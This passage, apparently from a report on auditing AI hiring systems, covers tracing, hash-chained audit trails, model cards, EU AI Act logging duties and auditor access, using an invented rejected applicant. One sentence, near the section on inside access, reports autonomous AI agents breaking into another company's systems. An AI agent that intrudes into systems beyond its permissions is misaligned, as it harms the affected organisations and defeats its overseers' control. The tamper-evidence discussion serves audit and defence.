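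For the hiring pipeline, the conventions suit the language model's summary best. An employer can also send records of the parser and the scoring model through OpenTelemetry, but it would have to define its own fields for the cut-off, its approval and the recruiter's decision. It would also need to turn on recording of the language model's input and output text, which is off by default, and keep all spans, although operators often keep only a sample to save money. A sample is enough to find out why a service is slow, but applicants whose spans were not in the sample have no trace.

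### Recording changes and approvals

The woman's trace shows that the software applied setting C-18. To learn who chose that setting and whether anyone approved it, an auditor needs a second kind of record, called an audit trail. It lists decisions about the system and changes to it in chronological order, and makes later edits to the record visible. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a design with three layers: capture, store and use.

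In the capture layer, small programs called emitters report technical events in a fixed format. The events include training runs, evaluations, deployments, changes of settings and incidents. People add events of their own, of three types:

- An approval authorises something, such as a new version of a model.
- A waiver permits a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a statement that something is true, for instance that an evaluation is complete.

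Each of these entries names the person responsible and gives the reason, what it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents.

Suppose the vendor can't fix the parser's trouble with sidebars until May. The head of recruitment signs a waiver that lets the employer keep using the parser until then, provided staff type in the dates by hand whenever the parser falls back to the main column. The trace of application 1047 has a fallback at step 4 and no typed dates, so the auditor can report that the employer broke the condition. If the waiver were in an email, the auditor might never learn about the condition.

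The store layer only adds events, and it gives them all the same core fields. These identify the event, its time and type, the system and the actor, and the model, data set and deployment concerned. A *details* field holds any further information, and the *prev_hash* and *curr_hash* fields link the event to the one before it. A signature is optional. An industry can add a "profile" with further requirements, such as an approval before every deployment.

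None of the core fields identifies a decision about a person. Nian and colleagues similarly criticize the design for following a model's life from training to monitoring but leaving out the steps of a single run, such as retries and fallbacks. The employer can work around the missing identifier by putting it in the *details* field and using the same version and setting numbers in both records. An auditor could then take C-18 from the trace and look up in the audit trail which manager chose it.

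The use layer lets auditors check that nobody has altered the trail, build a timeline for one deployment, compare two versions, or export part of the trail as evidence. The system can log each export as a new event to keep a record of who looked at what.

For vendors that refuse to hand over their internal logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a signed pointer, a public reference to one entry in the vendor's log and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and a code that identifies the exact file. The employer can save the pointer with its own records. If a court or regulator later obtains the log, an auditor can check that the entry is still the one the vendor referred to. Until then, the pointer proves little more than that the vendor recorded something, so it doesn't replace a contractual right to see the log.

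Ojewale and colleagues tested their design by writing a small Python library that records training runs, requests to a model, and approvals that people type in. They show that programmers can add it with a few lines of code. They leave to future research how auditors use such audit trails and whether having one changes anybody's behaviour.

### A hash chain with three events

The last two core fields before the signature, *prev_hash* and *curr_hash*, are what make alterations visible. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. Ojewale and colleagues use a standard method called SHA-256. In their chain, each hash covers the event and the hash before it:

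*h*₁ = SHA-256(event 1, "GENESIS")
*h*₂ = SHA-256(event 2, *h*₁)
*h*₃ = SHA-256(event 3, *h*₂)

The word "GENESIS" stands in for the missing hash before the first event. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the employer's trail might contain these events:

| Event | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: a manager raises the cut-off from 55 to 60 (C-18) and requests approval | GENESIS | a41f |
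| 2 | 4 March: the software applies C-18 to application 1047; approval still open | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | 5 March: the head of recruitment approves C-18 | 7c02 | e95b |

Suppose an administrator changes "approval still open" in event 2 to "approved" to hide that the employer used the cut-off before anyone had approved it. An auditor who recalculates the hash of event 2 now gets 1d6e, which doesn't match the 7c02 in the table. The administrator could replace 7c02 with 1d6e in that row, but event 3 would still list 7c02 as its previous hash, so the auditor would find a mismatch there.

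Changing the end of the chain is easier. If the administrator deletes event 3, events 1 and 2 still fit together. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who recalculates the chain can confirm that nobody has cut it short, but recalculating reveals only cuts at the beginning or in the middle. Their checking program reads only the log file, so it would accept a file missing its latest entries.

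An administrator can also rewrite the whole chain. After changing event 2, the administrator calculates its new hash, puts that hash into event 3, recalculates event 3's hash and repeats this for each later event. The resulting chain is false but consistent. A computer can do this quickly even for thousands of events, because the hashing method is public and needs no secret.

With digital signatures, the organisation that writes an event signs it with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An administrator who alters an event can't sign it again without the private key. But if the employer holds the key to its own log, it can alter events and sign them again. It is safer for each vendor to sign its own events, so that the employer can't change the parser's record of a failed attempt, and the parsing vendor can't change the history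 of the cut-off.

Signatures don't reveal that the end of a log is missing either, because the remaining events still have valid signatures. This is a weakness in the scale that Nian and colleagues use to grade protection, because it gives signed logs the top grade even though they could lose their last week of events unnoticed.

Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the organisation solves both problems. If the employer sends it to the auditor every night, the auditor receives e95b on 5 March. A trail that later stops at 7c02, or has a different hash for event 3, can't be the one that existed that night. The copy costs almost nothing and contains no information about applicants. It doesn't protect events recorded since the last copy, and it shows that the trail has changed but not what it used to contain. To recover the original text, someone outside the employer has to keep a copy of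 the trail itself.

### Keeping the content or only its hash

A log can contain a full copy of each input and output, or only a hash. With a hash, an auditor can confirm that a résumé is the one the parser received, but only if somebody still has the file. The parsing vendor deletes uploads after 90 days, and if the applicant has since edited or even re-saved her copy, the hash may no longer match.

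Logging hashes in place of personal data gives some privacy, but someone with the log can sometimes work out the original data. There are only about 40,000 possible birth dates for people alive today, so anyone with the log could calculate the hash of each one and see which matches. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal text as possible. Solozobov recommends hashes for personal data on the ground that they satisfy the EU's rule against collecting more than necessary, but this overstates how well hashes protect privacy.

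For decisions about people, it seems better to keep the content but store it separately from the main log. The employer encrypts the résumé, the extracted fields and the summary and stores them where only a few people can open them. The employer then adds a secret random value to each item to prevent guessing, calculates a hash, and records the hash in the main log. To erase an applicant's data, the employer destroys the content, the encryption key and the random value. The hash stays in the chain, so the rest of the log still passes the check.

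How much content the employer needs depends on whether anyone can run the module again:

- For the cut-off, the score and the setting are enough, since anyone can compare 57 with 60.
- The scoring model needs its exact input fields and version number, provided the vendor keeps old versions and can show that they still give the same score.
- The parsing vendor makes no promise to keep old versions, so the employer should store both the résumé and the extracted fields.
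- A language model may write a different summary each time. Some models accept a number called a seed, which is meant to make results repeatable, but the OpenTelemetry conventions describe the same result as only "more likely". The employer therefore has to store the exact instructions and fields it sent and the text it received.
- Nobody can rerun a recruiter. The log should show what was on the screen, what the recruiter opened, the decision and the reason.

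The last of these records also monitors an employee. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs as an excuse to surveil workers, and want access to the logs to be restricted and auditable. The employer could, for example, let auditors see how long each recruiter spent on a rejection but bar managers from using the figures to rank staff.

### What logging costs

Logging adds little delay. Aegis is a program that checks an AI agent's actions against a set of rules before they take effect and writes a signed, hash-chained record of each. Nian and colleagues report that, over 1,000 actions, checking and logging together added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Even if each of the nine steps in the woman's trace took the full 23.1 milliseconds, the total would be about a fifth of a second, compared with the more than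 five hours she waited for the recruiter.

The records also take little storage. Solozobov estimates that a record at the fullest level takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Nine records for each of the 5,120 rejections the employer sent in six months would take less than one gigabyte, not counting the résumé files. An employer therefore has no good reason to log some applicants in less detail than others to save space.

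Full records are harder to justify for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second, such as one that screens card payments for fraud. Extrapolating from published tests with smaller records, Solozobov estimates that the fullest records could slow down the protected log by a factor of 10 to 50. Nobody has yet measured the format in use, but the estimate makes shorter records a reasonable choice for routine payments. For hiring, most of the expense is in negotiating with vendors, adapting old software and guarding a store of sensitive files.

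### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and the deployer's own monitoring. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

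Both duties apply only to logs under the organisation's control. The scoring vendor would have to keep its log of scores and the employer its own log, but neither article requires them to combine the logs into a trace. The parser might be exempt altogether. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is essentially what a résumé parser does. The parser's vendor, whose mistake started the woman's rejection, could therefore argue that it never had a duty to log anything.

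Six months is also short. An auditor who began work in August 2026 on the applications from January to June could find the January logs gone, even if everyone had kept logs for the minimum period. The employer should set a longer period in its contracts to cover the time limit for legal claims and the next audit. Data-protection law limits how long personal data can be kept, so the employer also needs a written reason for the period it chooses.

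Solozobov says the Act requires "tamper-resistant" logs, but that word does not appear in the passages the paper quotes. A vendor could comply with an ordinary database table that its administrators can edit. An employer that wants hash chains, signatures or outside copies has to ask the vendor for them.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for hiring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, but an amendment postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

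Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging by AI systems, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were still drafts in 2025. Once a standard is finished, following it gives a vendor a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. An employer therefore can't tell from a vendor's promise to "log in line with the AI Act" which fields it will get, so the contract should list them.

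## Documenting the modules and how they connect

The trace of application 1047 shows that version 3.1 of the scoring model gave the woman 57 points. An auditor has to look in documents to find out which jobs the vendor designed the model for, whose careers it learned from, how well it did in tests, and which weaknesses its developers already knew about. The trace leaves these out because they predate the first application.

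### Four types of document

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page summary. A model card names the developer and version, lists the intended uses and those the developer advises against, and describes the test data. It also gives the results for each group and for combinations of groups. The combinations matter in hiring. The paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women, since it hired women as secretaries and Black people for its factories. But the secretaries it hired were white women, and the Black factory workers were men.

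A model card records what the vendor tested, on whom, and with what result. For the hiring pipeline, the decision threshold is the entry to read first, because the vendor may have tested at a different threshold from the one the employer uses. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state the threshold behind their results, and would like digital cards to have a slider so that readers can try others.

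An auditor who wants to know whose careers the model learned from needs a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) lists questions in seven groups: the data set's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution, and maintenance. The answer about labelling is especially important here because, if the vendor labelled past applicants "good" whenever a recruiter hired them, the model has learned to imitate those recruiters, including any dislike of career breaks.

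The term "system card" has two meanings. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), uses it for a developer's own account of a whole product, covering its intended use, models and data, performance and known limits. OpenAI and Anthropic publish such cards for their leading models, and Meta has published 22 about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the term for a scorecard that presents the results of an audit against 56 criteria. The criteria cover how people developed and assessed the data, model, code and system, reduced the risks of each and provided assurance. Either kind of card can help to show what the whole product does and where it fails, but an employer that receives one should check whether it contains the developer's claims or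 an auditor's findings.

The fourth type is an inventory that software can read. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) traces the idea to the bill of materials in manufacturing, a list of the parts in a product. Many software companies already keep such lists in one of two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models and data sets. It shows which systems contain a given component. If the parsing vendor announced that version 5.2 misreads sidebars, an employer with thirty pipelines could search its inventories and find the affected pipelines within minutes.

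### What falls between the documents

Suppose all the vendors supply thorough and accurate documents. According to the parser's card, the parser reads only the main column after two failed attempts. The scoring model's card lists "complete work history" as a required input. The woman still gets a low score, because the employer has connected a parser that sometimes returns half a work history to a model that needs all of it. Neither vendor had any reason to mention the other's product. Gebru and colleagues make the same point about electronics, where a small, seemingly harmless flaw in one component can seriously affect the whole circuit.

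Even the meaning of a module's output can be unclear. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. In 23 per cent of them, the outputs had names such as "Label 0", and it was hard to tell which sentiment each label meant. The invented pipeline has a similar problem with career breaks. The parser leaves the end date of a break blank if it finds no later job, and the scoring model treats a blank as proof that the person is still out of work.

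Someone therefore has to write down four things about each connection:

- **What the receiving module assumes about its input.** *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an extension of model cards that lists conditions a user must meet before running a model and the results to expect afterwards. With the parser's expected results next to the scoring model's conditions, the employer could have spotted the mismatch before launch.
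- **Who sets the cut-offs and other settings.** The record should name the role, the permitted range and the evidence behind the current value.
- **What happens on failure.** The log shows what a module did when something went wrong, and the document shows what it should have done.
- **Which changes call for a new test elsewhere.** If parser 5.3 starts to read sidebars, scores will rise for many people who have them, and a cut-off of 60 will let through a different group of applicants. The employer should retest the scores and the cut-off even though nobody has touched either.

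### A system record for the hiring pipeline

The employer can put all this on about one page. After the head of recruitment approved the new cut-off on 5 March, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Hiring pipeline |
|---|---|
| Record | Version 14, 5 March 2026; owner: head of recruitment |
| Purpose | Choosing whom to interview for advertised jobs; not for promotions or dismissals |
| People affected | Everyone who applies, including those whose file the parser cannot open |
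| Modules | Parser 5.2; scoring model 3.1; cut-off software; language model (dated version) with prompt 9; recruiter's review |
| Settings | Cut-off 60 (C-18), in use since 2 March, approved 5 March; evidence for the value: none, chosen to reduce the number of applications |
| Vendors' tests | Parser: equal error rates for men and women, all fields taken together. Scoring model: equal scores for men and women with equal dates |
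| Tests of the whole pipeline | None |
| Known limits | The parser can miss sidebars; long career breaks lower the score |
| Withheld by vendors | Training data of the scoring model and the language model; the weight of a career break |

| Connection | What the receiving module needs | If something fails | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé to parser | A file with readable text | Second attempt, then main column only; staff type in the dates (waiver until May) | A new parser version or file type |
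| Parser to scoring model | Every job, with dates | No check for missing jobs | A new version of either |
| Scoring model to cut-off | Scores on the scale in use when the employer chose the cut-off | No score: a recruiter decides | A new parser, model or cut-off |
| Parser to summary | Every job, with dates | No summary: the recruiter opens the résumé | A new parser, language model or prompt |
| Cut-off and summary to recruiter | Awareness that both depend on the same parsed fields | Applications wait in the queue | Any change above, or a new review screen |

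An auditor can learn from this record, before reading any logs, that nobody has tested the whole pipeline, that nobody had evidence for the cut-off, and that nothing stops an incomplete work history from reaching the scoring model. Most entries require no trade secrets, so the employer could write them after asking its vendors a few questions.

### How completely developers fill in such documents

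Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67 per cent of the models there had a model card. Across about 1.25 million cards, the median length was roughly 238 words, which leaves little room to describe intended uses, test results and limits.

Kadasi and colleagues had four people check each of their 500 models against the 39 entries in Hugging Face's template. They found that 96 per cent of the cards contained nothing about bias, risks and limitations, 85 per cent nothing about direct uses, and 68 per cent nothing about training data. Models with more downloads tended to have fuller cards. The researchers also report that about 88 per cent of developers who published a score overstated their model's performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers tested the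 models on other collections of text, as few developers had named their test data. A lower score on different text doesn't prove that the original was false, but it does show that an employer may learn little from a published score about how a model will perform on its own applicants.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate 97,940 inventories from public model pages. The inventories scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. All of them had the technical fields that the format requires, but only 39 per cent named a data set, 17 per cent listed technical limitations and 10 per cent included a safety assessment.

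Some of the study's other results probably reflect the tool more than the developers. The tool found no performance metric in any of the 97,940 cases, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards. The figures for data sets and limitations, which vary between models, are more informative than the zeros. Counting completed fields is also a poor test, because nearly every inventory had a description but all but 211 of these descriptions were only placeholder text.

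The design of a form seems to affect what people write in it. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the pages of 100 popular data sets on four websites in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023). On two of the sites, every page described the licence and terms of use, while on Hugging Face about half did. The researchers attribute such differences to whether a site's standard form has a field for the information. Only 2 per cent of the pages mentioned uses to avoid. An employer may therefore learn more from its vendors by sending them a form with the questions it needs answered than by asking for "documentation".

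For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about 30 widely used commercial AI agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Twenty-five of the 30 products had no published results from internal safety tests, and only four had a system card for the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Some of the products let business customers build their own agents. For these, the researchers describe the same split as in the hiring pipeline: the platform can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. Customers may be able to get more information privately, but they usually have to ask for it before signing a contract.

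### What vendors disclose and what they withhold

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 items of information. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed many of the items and added companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of released models. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so a buyer can't tell how much of a good result comes from a model having seen the questions before.

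Vendors sometimes withhold information about their training data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that the data may be proprietary or covered by a confidentiality agreement, and a list of sources could also invite copyright claims. Sometimes the vendor has no documentation to hand over because, as Verma and colleagues report, developers often regard writing it as slow, optional work.

These reasons justify withholding the data, but not withholding every fact about it. Where a developer can't describe its training data in full, Mitchell and colleagues still want basic figures on the groups in the data. In the index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may have pushed them to be open, though the study did not test this.

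In its contracts, the employer could ask each vendor for:

- a dated card for every version, before that version goes live
- the meaning of every input and output, including blanks, and a list of all fallbacks
- the period, countries and groups that the training data covers, and what the labels meant
- test results by group at the employer's own cut-off
- notice of updates and newly discovered faults, with time to retest before switching

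A small employer may lack the bargaining power to get all five. It can still compare vendors by their answers and note each refusal in the system record, so an auditor can see what the employer did not know when it bought the product.

The EU AI Act will help with some of this. Once its duties for hiring software apply, in December 2027, Article 11 will require the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before selling it and to keep the documentation up to date. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the system's purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier ones, and how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider must also describe how the software components feed into one another, where the training data came from, how humans oversee the system and how accurate it is for particular groups, and must include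 signed and dated test reports.

That list resembles the employer's system record, but it covers only the product that one provider sells. The scoring vendor would have to describe its model and cut-off software, but would describe the parser only as an external component that they interact with. The employer also has no general right to read this documentation. The Act intends it for the authorities and gives deployers a shorter set of instructions for use. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes the documentation as a key part of the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale. But for hiring software, the vendor carries out that assessment itself, so no one independent has to read the documentation first.

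Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components about information and technical access. Here the employer bought the parser separately, not as part of the scoring vendor's product, so it may have only its own contract to rely on. Developers of general-purpose models must also give certain information to companies that build on them. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the list of this information, which includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policies. The employer should read those policies before launch, in case they restrict the use of the language model in hiring.

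### Snapshots by the party under audit

Relying on any of these documents is risky because the company under audit writes them, and they may be out of date by the time an auditor reads them. Ojewale and colleagues describe model cards and datasheets as snapshots, often compiled by hand for a particular release. Mitchell and colleagues, who invented model cards, write that a card is only as accurate as its creators are honest. Gebru and colleagues, who invented datasheets, say that a datasheet does not prove what a data set contains. One of Mitchell and colleagues' examples shows how quickly a card can become outdated. The first version of a model that detects abusive comments did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth did much better, so a card for either version would mislead someone using the other.

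Tying each document to one version solves the problem of outdated documents. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes an inventory that contains a hash of the model file. An auditor with access to the scoring model can hash the file in use and check that the documents belong to it. The employer can also save a dated copy of each card and refer to it in the audit trail whenever someone approves a new version. If the vendor later adds a warning about career breaks, the saved copy will show whether the head of recruitment could have known about it in March. Tying documents to a version doesn't work as well for the language model, because the employer never has the file and must trust the version name that the vendor's server returns.

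A vendor could still attach an invented accuracy figure to the right file, but software can reduce the opportunity to do so. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that creates and signs the inventory while the model is training, so nobody has to enter the data sets and settings afterwards. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want the people who create a data set to think about its risks as they write. The two approaches can be combined, with software recording versions, files and hashes, and people writing about purposes, assumptions and limits.

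The auditor should then test some of what those people wrote. For the parser, the auditor could upload twenty résumés that list the current job in a sidebar and compare the extracted fields with the originals.

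## Getting access to the evidence

Anyone who can upload a file can test the parser with twenty résumés, but an auditor who wants to know why the scoring model lowers scores for career breaks needs the vendor's help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which an auditor submits inputs and sees only outputs, from white-box access to everything inside a model, with many levels of partial access between them. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to a developer's documents, code, data and internal test results.

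In a pipeline, logged decisions should count as a separate level of access, because the deployer often has them and little else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical case as a company that uses another company's model and has the logs, prompts and settings, but not the model's internals or training data.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can settle | A question it cannot settle |
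|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Results of applications that the auditor submits | Does a career break lower the chance of an interview? | Which module is responsible? |
| Logged decisions | Traces, settings and outcomes of real applications | Did women pass the cut-off less often than men from January to June? | Would the woman with the career break have passed if the parser had read her current job? |
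| The model's internals | The scoring model, to run and inspect | What score does version 3.1 give her with the correct dates? | Did the recruiter open her résumé? |
| Records and staff | Contracts, emails, approvals, interviews | Who chose the cut-off, and on what evidence? | Do men and women with equal dates get equal scores? |

An auditor may have any of these without the others. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

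### How much access is enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model, because its answers are concrete evidence about the system. Casper and colleagues consider query access insufficient, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and an auditor finds only the failures that the chosen queries trigger.

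Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more access makes audits more accurate. They built 1,650 small classifiers and measured the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. Simulated auditors then estimated this gap from 4 to 100 queries, with access ranging from the bare prediction to every internal layer. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own analysis software was powerful enough, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is calculated from outputs alone.

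Another of their experiments tested whether an auditor can tell if the answers a developer reports are genuine, and the result depended on the auditor's access. With only yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw score helped, and so did seeing the first and last internal layers.

These classifiers used five inputs and artificial data, so the exact figures don't carry over to hiring, though the general pattern probably does. If the scoring vendor refuses to open its model, an auditor checking the fairness criterion can ask for more test runs instead and lose little. An auditor with reason to doubt the vendor's answers should insist on seeing more.

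Vendors worry that auditors will leak their models, but can grant access without handing over a copy. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its parameters. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving general auditors read-only access to policies and personnel records, while technical evaluators examine the model in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data.

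### Gathering evidence without cooperation

Outside auditors can set up test accounts for invented users and record what happens, often with software that operates a web browser. In the hiring example, a test account would show whether the employer displays its notice about the scoring software before the upload.

Researchers can also send employers paired applications, such as the matched résumés with and without a career break. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on the largest such study in the US, in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. It reports that employers discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of the positions. Such studies measure real decisions, but they deceive employers and take up recruiters' time.

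Users can also donate data. The Markup, a US news organisation, built Citizen Browser to collect such data. In hiring, rejected applicants could donate their résumés and the times of their rejection emails. A rejection that arrives at three in the morning suggests that no recruiter was involved. But people who feel wronged are more likely to take part, so donations are better for discovering a problem than for estimating how common it is.

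Freedom-of-information requests work only for public bodies, but job applicants in the EU and the UK can ask a private employer for the personal data it holds about them and pass the reply on to auditors.

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations about audit tools, and many said that getting access to evidence was hard. Journalists and researchers often have to write their own programs to collect data from web pages, and these scrapers break when a page changes. Reddit and Twitter began charging heavily for the data connections that some auditors relied on. Platforms that still offer access often ask auditors to state their purpose in advance, which can compromise the study. One government auditor spent 90 per cent of the time working out what the tables and columns meant.

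Practitioners also feared legal action. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no clear exemption for public-interest research. A journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane". In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with donated data. It first suggested that a Federal Trade Commission privacy order required this, but backtracked when the Commission called that inaccurate. Some practitioners said the organisations they audited had blocked publication or narrowed the audit's scope.

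### Whether inside access is a trap

The practitioners disagreed about whether to seek access from the operator. The same journalist said "inside access can actually be a trap", because an auditor inside the company sees very little, whereas outputs show the effect on people's lives. Another practitioner wanted platforms to supply data for controlled experiments. A third wished for a way to force companies to hand over data, because they usually give access only to people who will say nice things about them. An internal auditor thought controlling the data gave the audit team power, because colleagues who disliked its findings could not get the data elsewhere.

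The journalist's advice suits social media better than hiring. An outsider can collect many of a platform's outputs because millions of users see them, whereas each rejected applicant receives one email. An auditor of the hiring pipeline therefore needs inside access, but should worry about who chooses the data and who controls the report.

Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation by three outside researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

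Bommasani and colleagues obtained much better terms from pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played online games. It gave them records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, in which they found racial disparities that the company's own published analysis had not shown. The agreement, which they reprint, includes these terms:

- The researchers show the company each paper at least 30 days before publication. The company can have confidential information removed, but only if it supplied that information in writing, marked as confidential, and the information is not already public.
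- The company can delay a paper for up to 30 more days to apply for a patent.
- If the findings are negative, the company can start to fix the problem and have the paper mention its efforts.
- The company must let the researchers disclose enough about the data for a complete and accurate account of the results.
- The researchers encrypt the data, log who has access, share it with nobody, make no attempt to identify applicants, and delete everything within 24 hours of the end of the agreement.
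- Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice.

The company therefore had no veto over the results, but it could have stopped the study by ending the agreement early. The researchers would have kept the right to publish, but they would have had to stop using the data within 30 days. The deletion rule also prevents anyone from rechecking the results. An auditor who uses this agreement as a model should ask for a fixed term and for a neutral body to keep a sealed copy of the data.

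The records also ended with the vendor's recommendation, so the researchers could not see what employers did with it. In the invented pipeline, the auditor would need agreements with the employer and all three vendors, and each would have to supply its records under the shared application number.

### Missing group data

Even with every log, an auditor may be unable to compare groups, because demographic data may be missing. In the pymetrics records, race is missing for 60 per cent of applicants and gender for 52 per cent. Some applicants decline to answer. Each employer decides whether pymetrics may ask, and may already have collected the answers in its own system. In the EU, data-protection law also restricts the collection of data on ethnicity.

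Self-reporting is the most accurate method for the people who answer, and they know what they are disclosing, but the resulting file is sensitive and has to be protected. Errors arise because some people don't answer. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported race and left out positions with fewer than 30 answers, so they expect that they understated the total amount of adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the impact ratio for any single position could be too high or too low if people who leave the question blank fare differently from those who answer.

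An auditor can also infer which groups people belong to from their names or where they live. A common US method estimates race by combining census figures on the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods. It covers nearly everyone with a name and address, but some of its estimates are wrong, and it attaches a sensitive label to people who may have refused to give one.

A trusted third party, such as a university, can hold the group data, match it to the outcomes and return only totals, so neither the employer nor the vendors see anyone's group label. However, some records will fail to match, and one more organisation will hold a sensitive file. Totals can also expose individuals in small groups. If only one person from a group applied and the total shows no interviews for that group, anyone who sees the total can work out that person's result.

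Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and the employer interviews 75 of the women and 100 of the men. The selection rates are 15 and 20 per cent, and the impact ratio is 0.75. An auditor who doesn't know this guesses each applicant's sex from the first name and gets a fifth of each group wrong:

| Label | Who has this label | Interviewed | Measured rate |
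|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 400 women and 100 men | 60 + 20 = 80 | 16% |
| Man | 400 men and 100 women | 80 + 15 = 95 | 19% |

The gap has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 3, and the ratio has risen to 0.84, so the employer now appears to meet the 0.8 threshold. In general,

measured gap = (1 − *p* − *q*) × true gap

where *p* is the share of people labelled women who are men, and *q* the share of people labelled men who are women. Here both are 0.2, so the auditor sees 60 per cent of the true gap.

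The auditor could estimate *p* and *q* from applicants who stated their sex, then divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the 5 points. This works only if mislabelled people fare as well as others of their own sex. If a recruiter reacts to names, a woman with a name that looks male may do better than other women, and the correction will be wrong. The fifth of applicants who chose to leave the employer's form blank may also differ from those who answered, so it seems better to report the range of possible ratios for them than to guess.

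### Checking that the evidence comes from the system in use

An operator may show auditors a different system from the one it uses for real decisions, so the contract should allow unannounced tests. For a hiring system, the contract lets the auditor submit test applications through the ordinary upload page at any time during the year, without telling the employer when or under which names. The auditor compares the results with those of the announced tests, then withdraws the applications and removes them from the statistics.

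The auditor should also check the vendor's model against the live logs by rerunning the saved fields of randomly chosen real applications through it. Application 1047 should score 57 again. If 5 per cent of the live scores don't match the model, 60 random reruns have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mismatch. Language-model summaries vary from run to run, so the auditor has to compare many at once, for example by counting how often they mention a career break.

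To check the version, the auditor compares the hashes of the model under audit and its settings with those in the audit trail, then repeats the check later. But if the scoring vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor calculates the hash, and the auditor has to trust the vendor that the hashed file produces the live scores.

### Testing a model without seeing it

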